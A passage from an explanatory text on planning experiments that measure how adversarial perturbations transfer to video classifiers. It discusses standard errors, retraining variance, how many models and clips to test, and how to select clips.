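clips for each kind. To detect that flipping the clips costs 10 points more for ResNets than for transformers, they need about twice as many, because that comparison combines the errors of four results.

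These figures treat each kind of target as a single trained model. Training the same network again from different random weights gives a somewhat different success rate, and extra clips can't reduce this variation. If it has a standard deviation of σ, and the researchers test M models on n clips each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√((σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / M)

The next table assumes that σ is 5 points and p is 75 per cent. The value of σ is a guess, and a pilot study should measure it.

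| Models of each kind | Clips per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.4 |

Testing ten times as many clips barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 400 tests over five models reduces it by more than 40%. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference takes about six models of each kind, or 48 video models for the whole experiment. The experiment also needs several copies of each image surrogate, because any one copy may happen to be unusually good.

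Published measures of stability don't always include the variation from retraining the models. Hwang and colleagues recomputed the transfer between the same two trained models on ten different samples of images. The standard deviation was 1.88 points with 500 images and 0.77 with 5,000. These figures measure how much the result depends on the choice of images, but not how much it would change if they retrained the models.

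Choosing clips also becomes harder with many models. Wei and colleagues used only clips that all six of their video models, which were between 75 and 80 per cent accurate on Kinetics, classified correctly. If six models with 77 per cent accuracy made errors independently, they would all be right on 21 per cent of clips, and 48 such models would all be right on almost none. Real models tend to fail on the same clips, so more would remain, but these would mostly be easy clips, which are harder to turn into errors. It would be better to test each target on the clips it classifies correctly, and to check whether the conclusions also hold for the clips that all the targets get right.
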